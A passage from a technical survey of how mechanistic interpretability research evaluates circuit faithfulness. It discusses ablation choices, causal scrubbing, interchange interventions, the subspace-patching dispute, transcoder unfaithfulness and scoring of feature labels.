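| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses in the third column are for the pairs misranked under resampling, and they are small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points is only one or two prompts, and another hundred prompts might well reverse which circuit is better. The figures of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent therefore include many near-ties, where choosing the wrong circuit would make little difference. Some misrankings under resampling were more serious. Among the edited circuits, 333 of 2,879 led to a loss of at least five points.

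Mean and zero ablation look much worse. When Geng and colleagues used zero ablation to score edited circuits for the year task, the scores misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs, no better than chance, and the misranked pairs lost 25.5 points on average. But the agreement test still used resampling, so these figures partly measure how much the results of the two ablations differ. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit can be better at one task and worse at the other without either score being wrong.

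Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit compute normally during a test, but many of their inputs have been replaced. A circuit may therefore score well because it works well with the replacement inputs rather than because it does what the model does on an ordinary run.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in agreement by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the model's original signals at connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of signals on one set of prompts, and counted a success only if a selection that corrected the ranking there also corrected it on the other set. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was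 enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can change which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion had made the original ranking wrong, because a search with 50 attempts might also overturn many correct rankings, especially close ones. The agreement test also ran the circuits on replaced signals, so it shows which circuit is better in an altered context, not in the intact model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement concerns behaviour, not mechanism. They also warn that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they don't propose restoration as a replacement for the usual score.

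### Reporting several tests

One response to these problems is to report more than one score. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with six tests. Two measure how well the circuit preserves the model's performance, one using replacements from an altered input and the other using zeros or averages. The other four check whether the search finds a similar circuit from different samples of prompts, whether the circuit still works on reworded or otherwise altered prompts, whether it beats other circuits of the same size (some chosen at random), and whether it transfers to a related task.

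CircuitKIT's results for IOI in GPT-2 small justify the extra work. A circuit found by the EAP-GP method scored a perfect 1.000 with replacements from altered sentences but only 0.217 with zero ablation. A circuit found by IBCircuit scored 0.490 and 0.709 on the same tests. The choice of ablation therefore reverses the ranking of the two methods, although each figure comes from a single run. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with showing that such reversals can happen, but Miller and colleagues made the narrower claim that comparing methods against an answer key can mislead if the key assumes a different ablation.

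Reporting both scores discourages readers from relying on either alone, but it doesn't explain why they differ. The circuit may score 0.217 because it lacks parts that recognise the sentence as one that needs a name, or because the zeros disrupted parts of the circuit that work properly on an ordinary run. Deciding between these explanations takes a further experiment, such as restoring particular signals to see which ones recover the performance.

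Agreement between several measures of one ablation is weaker support than agreement between ablations, because any distortion in the ablated runs affects all the measures. Geng and colleagues scored their circuits with KL divergence, logit difference and a similar difference in probabilities, all taken from the same ablated runs. Among the automatically found circuits from ordinary language models, all three measures gave a better score to the circuit with lower agreement in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

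### Whether stating the ablation is enough

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, ablate them at particular token positions if the circuit specifies positions, describe the procedure exactly, and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. One could then answer the criticism of faithfulness scores by saying that every score is sound once its ablation and task are stated. The compiled model is the best case for this view, because its two circuits no longer look like rival answers once someone specifies whether reading positions is part of the task.

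The reply works less well for choices that have no obvious connection to the task. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from about seven sentences per template, and the circuit's score rises as that number grows. Averaging over more sentences doesn't change the task the circuit performs, and neither does changing the order of averaging. Researchers should report these details, but they are better understood as sources of measurement error than as part of the question.

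Stating which ablation was used also doesn't remove the circuit's failures. The spread in scores across sentences appeared within a single, fully specified test. And if a circuit of edges scores well above 100 per cent when the test follows its own edges and positions, it doesn't match the model on the task its discoverers chose.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers usually want to know what the model does without ablation. A statement such as "this circuit recovers 87 per cent of the logit difference under mean ablation of whole heads" can be true but describes only the ablated model. To apply it to the intact model, researchers must assume that the circuit's parts behave in much the same way when inputs from outside the circuit are replaced by averages. They can check this assumption by comparing the circuit's activations under ablation with those in the intact model on the same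 sentence, but a score based only on outputs doesn't include that comparison.

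## Matching the model's outputs and matching its computation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if the steps it describes match the steps the model takes. They cite Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI circuit as an example of the first sense.

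A small logical function is enough to show the difference. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- Algorithm 1 computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (the inputs are not both 1), then outputs 1 if both results are 1.
- Algorithm 2 computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", then outputs 1 if either result is 1.

| A | B | OR | NAND | Output of algorithm 1 | B but not A | A but not B | Output of algorithm 2 |
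|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are identical, but the intermediate values differ in every row.

### What explanatory faithfulness assumes

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful to a model, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own. The explanation therefore has to be detailed enough to run like a program. A diagram of heads and arrows would not qualify unless it specified what each head computes.

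The definition assumes that the model contains something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. By structure they mean regularity that allows a shorter description, as when one equation and the starting conditions replace a thousand recorded positions of a pendulum. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned such regularities, though they accept that models may also memorise some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

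Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science because nobody can check an explanation directly against the ur-explanation. The argument is that if successful scientific theories were not at least roughly true, their success would be a miracle. They argue that, similarly, a network that predicts new data well probably contains structures that correspond to the world. An explanation, in turn, probably corresponds to the structures in the network if it predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm that those activations represent something. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

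The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because two different explanations might both succeed. The argument also depends on evidence from inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that passing statistical tests like those of Shi and colleagues would give some reason to believe that a circuit is explanatorily faithful, though they concede that the usual significance levels may be much too weak for this. A greater weakness is that those tests compare outputs, and outputs cannot distinguish the two XOR algorithms.

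### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations are unique by counting them. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

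In the first, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit on its own and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer. They then tried to label every neuron in the perfect circuits with a logic gate. A label was acceptable if they could divide the neuron's activations into a range meaning 0 and a range meaning 1 that matched the gate.

In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate values of the two XOR algorithms in the table. They counted a match as perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect on the output that the algorithm predicted.

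| What they counted | Number in one network |
|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Acceptable interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

The 159 matches included perfect matches for both algorithms, so the network passed a causal test for computing OR and NAND, and also for computing "B but not A" and "A but not B".

The number of interpretations is so large partly because one neuron can fit several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as 1, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Either label is acceptable as long as the later neurons can also be labelled consistently. The two labels conflict as descriptions of a logic gate, but only because both leave out part of what the neuron does. An account that allowed three values would avoid the conflict.

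The criterion for circuits was also looser than Wang and colleagues' three criteria together. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so some of the 85 circuits may differ by just an unnecessary neuron. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring smaller circuits would solve the problem. In their experiments, this preference didn't single out one explanation, and they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

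Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with more networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the result may not apply to them. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but that network also had only one simple task.

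Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the XOR network still performs only one computation, which the tests fail to identify. This would be a fair defence of the idea that there is a computation for explanations to describe. But it weakens their method for recognising a correct explanation, since two incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues are undecided about whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a model may likewise need only to predict and control its behaviour.

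### Circuits that work differently after pruning

When several circuits fit a model's outputs, a search that rewards good outputs may return one that the model doesn't use. A replication published in February 2026 found clear cases of this. It repeated 2025 work in which Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. Such models should be easier to understand because each component connects to only a few others. The researchers find a circuit by pruning the model, which means searching for a small set of nodes that still performs a task when they ablate everything else.

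The replication confirmed much of the original result. On two of three simple language tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same performance, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The researcher then ran four tests of whether the circuits reflected the original models.

One test used a nonsense version of a task, which the model had no reason to have learned. In the ordinary task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo went home," and continues with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate on the nonsense task. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for similar performance, so the larger size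 was some evidence of a problem. Still, because pruning can find an accurate circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, accuracy doesn't prove that the model contains the circuit.

Another test compared attention patterns in the full and pruned models. The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task relied on one attention head. In the full model, this head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes had large values only at names, so averaging over all the tokens gave little except information about the name. The circuit therefore left out how the full model finds the name.

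Some nodes also had different roles in the two models. One was active on female names in the pruned model but on male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned model alone would have misdescribed their roles in the full model.

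The last test was whether circuits respond to new inputs as the model does. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 when both names had the same gender.

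This is stronger evidence than a low score under a new ablation would be, because it concerns how the intact model responds to ordinary sentences. But the conclusion is narrow. The researcher blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training, and used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought averages might have given more faithful ones.

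Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. Ablating most of a model makes its activations smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. A few nodes that add only a little to the right answer can then be enough to produce it. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so layer normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

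### A replacement that memorises

Pruned circuits at least consist of parts of the original model, whereas many recent circuits include parts of substitute networks called transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that takes the input to one of the model's layers and predicts the layer's output, using many features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers replace MLP layers with transcoders because interactions between transcoder features are much easier to trace.

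In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note published by Anthropic, Chris Olah (2025) warns that moving from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was a bigger change than he had realised. Sparse autoencoders describe what a model's activations contain, and a poor description may be hard to use but not misleading. Transcoders replace a computation, so they can predict the right output by a mechanism the model doesn't use.

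To demonstrate this, Olah starts from a layer whose computation is known exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The layer treats each number separately, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these features. Then he made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear repeatedly. With p as only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises p and outputs p:

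p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the list, and λ and b are constants learned in training. If λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives a sum of 3, the ReLU gives 1 and the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, ...). But the original layer has no feature for p. It handles each of the three 1s separately, which takes three active features instead of one. The transcoder's training penalises active features, so memorising p lowers the training loss if p is common enough.

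The two mechanisms can give different results on unfamiliar inputs. If the first three numbers are 2, 1 and 1, the right output is 2, 1 and 1, but the memorised feature on its own would contribute 2, 2 and 2.

Olah expects such errors to be limited in real models, because a transcoder replaces only one layer at a time and has to predict the true activations after each layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But the toy example shows that matching activations after each layer does not guarantee the same mechanism. It also shows a gap in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition, which compares activations layer by layer. A transcoder that memorised p could closely match the original activations on its training data, and so score well, while using a different mechanism within the layer.

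Olah's proposed remedy compares how the outputs change, as well as what they are. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the true layer at p, raising the first number changes only the first output. With the memorised feature, it changes the first three outputs together:

| | True layer | Memorised feature (λ = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first input on outputs 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
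| Effect of the second input on outputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect of the third input on outputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He notes that a transcoder can partly get around the penalty by learning features that are barely active but change steeply, which alter the Jacobian while adding little to the loss. He also notes that a perfect match may not be desirable. In a real model, one neuron often contributes to several features, so the layer's own Jacobian probably contains interference that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the note as very preliminary. It shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the layer doesn't use, but it doesn't measure how often this happens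 in transcoders trained on language models.

### Testing what each part computes

Output tests become much stricter if researchers say in advance what each part of the model computes, because every such claim implies that certain activations are interchangeable. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, is based on this idea. Researchers supply a graph of the model, a simpler graph of the algorithm they think it implements, and a map from each step of the algorithm to a part of the model.

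In the post's example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D computes whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, part C and the third number don't affect the output. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's check should give the same result for both. The researchers can therefore run the model on the first input but give A the activation it has on the second. They can replace C's activation with its value on any input. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the inputs, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

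This test can distinguish between explanations that agree on every output. Suppose that a network uses algorithm 2 for XOR, but a researcher mistakenly thinks that the part computing "B but not A" computes OR. OR gives 1 on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so if the researcher were right, swapping that part's activations between these inputs would not change the output. The researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and replaces the part's activation with its value on (1, 0), which is 0. The output changes from 1 to 0, so the hypothesis fails.

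Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The researchers had already worked out that two attention heads check whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and whether the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They then specified in more detail what information these heads depend on:

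| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, and details for the first two | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, and details for the third | 84% |
| Roles of the three heads, and details for all of them | 72% |

More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so any mistakes do more damage. Scores for vague and detailed hypotheses are therefore not comparable. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways. They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. After they revised the account to let the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one, and added some other routes for information, it recovered 86 per cent.

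A wrong hypothesis can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't determine which one a component detects. It can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit, because scrambling them may improve performance and offset errors elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests exposing such omissions by letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

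Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that it made explanations look bad because they were unimpressive, and that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. He came to think that researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter agreed that the scores were usually low but pointed out that explanations of some very small models, such as one that performs modular arithmetic, had held up well. A strict test should give incomplete explanations low scores, so low scores don't show that the test is faulty. But the two small experiments can't show that Shlegeris's pessimistic judgement about the wider field is correct.

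### Predicting the effect of a swap

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones that should be equivalent and tests whether anything changes. The other main approach replaces activations with ones that should differ and tests for a particular change. This approach belongs to the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if it faithfully simplifies the network's detailed workings, so that interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

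The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. Researchers run a network that may be using algorithm 1 for XOR on (0, 0), where OR is 0 and NAND is 1. They then replace only the activation that supposedly stands for OR with its value on (1, 1), where OR is 1. Both of the algorithm's intermediate values are now 1, so the network should output 1 if it uses this algorithm. This prediction is demanding because the correct answer for both (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0. If the activation actually stood for "B but not A", it would be 0 on both inputs, and the swap would do nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

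Méloux and colleagues used this test for their second strategy, and both XOR algorithms scored 100 per cent in one network. This was possible because each algorithm could be matched with a different group of neurons and different boundaries between 0 and 1. A perfect score therefore supports a claim about particular neurons under the swaps made, but it doesn't rule out a rival algorithm located elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues think the full theory could be stricter than this score, because an explanation must account for every state of the network, including the parts that the explanation leaves out.

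Researchers also have to choose which algorithms to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that if they choose the wrong ones, they may miss the model's real causal structure. Once they have chosen an algorithm, distributed alignment search (DAS) can help locate the algorithm's variables in the model. It uses gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that behaves like one of those variables. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so DAS can find information that no single neuron carries. But searching so many combinations can also find one that produces the predicted outputs in an unexpected way.

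### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is:

0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x

Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is connected but dormant, since it is always 0.

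Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in information from a run on x = 5. Patching unit 3 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally also changes the output to 5. This patch raises the sum of the two units from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the right effect without changing unit 3, because the variation in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, activates unit 2, which is dormant in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

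They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small. The IOI task requires information about whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in an MLP layer that plays little part in the IOI circuit, and another in the residual stream after the same layer, where the information should be. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

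| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. (Nothing there is strictly disconnected from the output, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name mover heads don't read.) In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. MLP layers have many dimensions that are disconnected from the output, including at least 2,304 of the 3,072 in this one. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is poor evidence of anything the model learned.

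Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion". Activations normally vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part, which they regard as an ordinary fact about the network's geometry. They also argue that the experiment on the MLP layer failed to find anything, since the patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, while their own work had routinely produced much higher accuracies, such as about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to a task, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

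The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions would also classify the correct answer, unit 3, as an illusion. Wu and colleagues split unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same inputs of 1 and 5, patching along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 seems to be an illusion too.

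This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1, and the connected part is shorter. Rescaling it gives an output of exactly 5, so unit 3 passes the test. The apparent illusion therefore gets smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say in a footnote. But the combination of units 1 and 2 also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The toy network therefore illustrates well how the illusion arises but can't show whether the test for it works.

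Makelov and colleagues also concede that if the toy model's hidden layer is described with rotated axes, the supposedly illusory direction takes the role of unit 3, so the mathematics doesn't make either description the true one. They argue that this doesn't carry over to GPT-2, where the new axes would have to mix activations from separate components. The best evidence for their view is the bottom row of the table. Replacing the whole MLP layer's activations with those from the other run doesn't make the model switch names, so the layer doesn't normally pass this information on. The layer could still contain two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

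Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once each side states its purpose, because a direction found by DAS can help predict and control a model even if it uses a dormant pathway. They are right that it can be useful, but this doesn't settle what the direction reveals about the unmodified model. Makelov and colleagues give an example using ROME, a method for editing facts. Earlier research had found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact did not appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that its effect almost vanishes without the direction's disconnected part. An engineer who only wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can still use the edit, but its success is not evidence that the layer had stored the tower's location.

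## Where human judgement enters mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can understand, hence the early comparison with recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Yet the three circuit criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) don't measure whether anyone understands a circuit or finds it convincing. They apply to a set of components, not to the account of what each one does. If someone swapped the names "induction head" and "S-inhibition head" throughout Wang and colleagues' paper, the explanation would be false, but the IOI circuit would still recover 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. (Causal scrubbing does test such descriptions.)

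Minimality comes closest to a measure of readability, because a small circuit is usually easier to follow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, expected larger circuits to be more faithful but harder to interpret, so they looked for circuits with only 1 to 2 per cent of a model's connections that still recovered at least 85 per cent of its performance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at this level of detail, so even a 1 per cent circuit has about 325, and listing them explains little until someone works out what they do.

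Human judgement enters mechanistic interpretability when researchers compare new circuits with ones that people found earlier, or give components and features short verbal labels. It also enters when they train models to describe activations in prose, which they have recently begun to do.

### Scoring a circuit against an earlier one

Researchers had mapped circuits in GPT-2 small by hand for a few tasks before automatic searches became common. They could then judge a search method by how much of a known circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues asked whether circuits that do well on this test are also faithful.

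They examined edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that estimates the effect of ablating each connection instead of measuring it:

estimated effect = (signal on the altered input − signal on the ordinary input) × slope of the loss

The loss is the task score with its sign reversed, and the slope is how fast the loss changes when the signal changes slightly. Suppose ablation lowers a signal from 10 to 0, and the loss stays at 0 until the signal drops below 5, then rises steadily to 4. The slope at 10 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect, although the true effect is 4. Hanna and colleagues' improved method, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points along the way. With points at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average slope is −0.32, and multiplying it by the signal's change of −10 gives an estimate of 3.2.

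EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with the published ones but were not always faithful. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90 per cent of the published IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0 per cent. On the task of choosing a year later than a given one, the equivalent circuit scored 51 per cent.

The score of 0 is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in their test, whereas Hanna and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, including those of MLP layers, so a circuit with all the published heads could still fail because it lacked an MLP layer. The 51 per cent is better evidence that overlap can mislead, because the published circuit for years does include MLP layers.

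Missing a single connection can make a circuit unfaithful. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuit of about 250 connections overlapped more than EAP-IG's with a circuit based on measured effects, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think EAP probably missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. Overlap gives this connection the same weight as any other.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on other tasks. They measured overlap as shared parts divided by all parts, as DeYoung and colleagues had done for highlighted phrases. Across eight tasks, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.87, but moderate overlap predicted little. The circuits for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capitals task, while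 the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

Researchers still use published circuits to check new ones. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to cut connections from GPT-2 small until a small, faithful circuit remained. Because such a program might learn to exploit flaws in its faithfulness reward, Khadka also measured "ground-truth recovery", the share of components identified by earlier researchers that also appear in the new circuit. Khadka argues that recovering these components shows that the circuit captures the real mechanism, because people found them without using the program's reward.

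On six tasks that the program had not trained on, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier work had named. But this measure does not penalise extra components, so the whole model would score 44 out of 44. The six circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so circuits this large could include many of the right heads by chance. Khadka found that random circuits of the same size were unfaithful, which is good evidence that the program had chosen useful connections. To judge whether 42 is a high score, one would also need to know how many of the named components random circuits contain.

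### Whether a published circuit is like a human rationale

Overlap with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is evidence about the model, not a measure of plausibility, because they identified the circuit's heads by intervening on the model. Their experiments turned up unexpected components, such as the backup heads, which no annotator's idea of the task could have revealed. Scoring a circuit against one that people found does resemble scoring a model's highlights against words that annotators marked, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using people's answers to test faithfulness. But annotators mark words without looking inside the model, whereas Wang and colleagues ran experiments on it.

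Matching a circuit that earlier researchers found is imperfect evidence, because those researchers also made choices and mistakes. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit failed their own test of completeness, so a new search that found the missing parts would appear to have added wrong ones. DeYoung and colleagues had the same problem with incomplete human rationales.

Khadka's argument about independence is also only partly right. A program that had merely learned to exploit its reward would be unlikely to find the same components as earlier researchers. But researchers commonly find circuits by resample ablation, which Khadka's reward also depends on. If resample ablation misses a component, such as a backup, both the old circuit and the new one may omit it.

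### Labels and how researchers score them

Even a perfect circuit needs labels before it explains anything. This is especially true when its parts are features from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained only to rebuild activations from a few features, whether or not people can understand them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the usual way to label these features. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes down what they have in common. The label is then scored on how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text. OpenAI researchers first automated this procedure in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2.

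Here is an invented example. A labeller sees passages from travel articles and gives a feature the label "rivers":

| Passage | Prediction from the label | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| "a cruise on the Danube" | high | high |
| "lunch beside the Seine" | high | high |
| "a new phone contract" | low | low |
| "a week in the Atlas Mountains" | low | high |
| "the stream had frozen" | high | low |

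The feature actually responds to the names of geographical features. If nearly all the names in the test articles belong to rivers, passages like the last two will be rare, so the label will score well.

This test is much better than asking people whether a label sounds right, because it checks the label against the network. It can therefore reject a label that everyone finds convincing, much as forward simulation can in NLP. Human concepts still limit the result, because a labeller can propose only patterns that it notices and can put into words.

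Predicting when a feature is active also doesn't show how its activity affects the output. A feature that responds to insults might make a model reply politely, make it insult the user back, or have no effect. Šekrst and Geld report that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their test can't distinguish a label for a neuron's real role from a label for something that correlates with it, and that a successful label may fail on different data.

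Researchers can test a feature's role by intervening on it. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The label "the word Dallas" might have predicted the first feature's activations on this prompt equally well, but it would have given no reason to expect "Sacramento". Such experiments take a lot of human work for every prompt. The features also belonged to a substitute network, although the researchers observed the effect in the original model.

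A label's high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. Even a network with random weights converts the same word into the same numbers each time, so some of its activations may follow particular words closely, and a label that names those words could predict them. Lyu and colleagues recommend randomising a model's weights and checking that the explanation changes. Doing the same for labels would help separate what the network has learned from patterns already in the text.

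### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A short label describes one feature, but an activation usually contains many. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns a whole activation into a few short passages of English. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description. The reconstructor predicts the activation from this description alone.

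The pair's score compares the reconstruction with the simplest possible guess, the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared error of the average activation)

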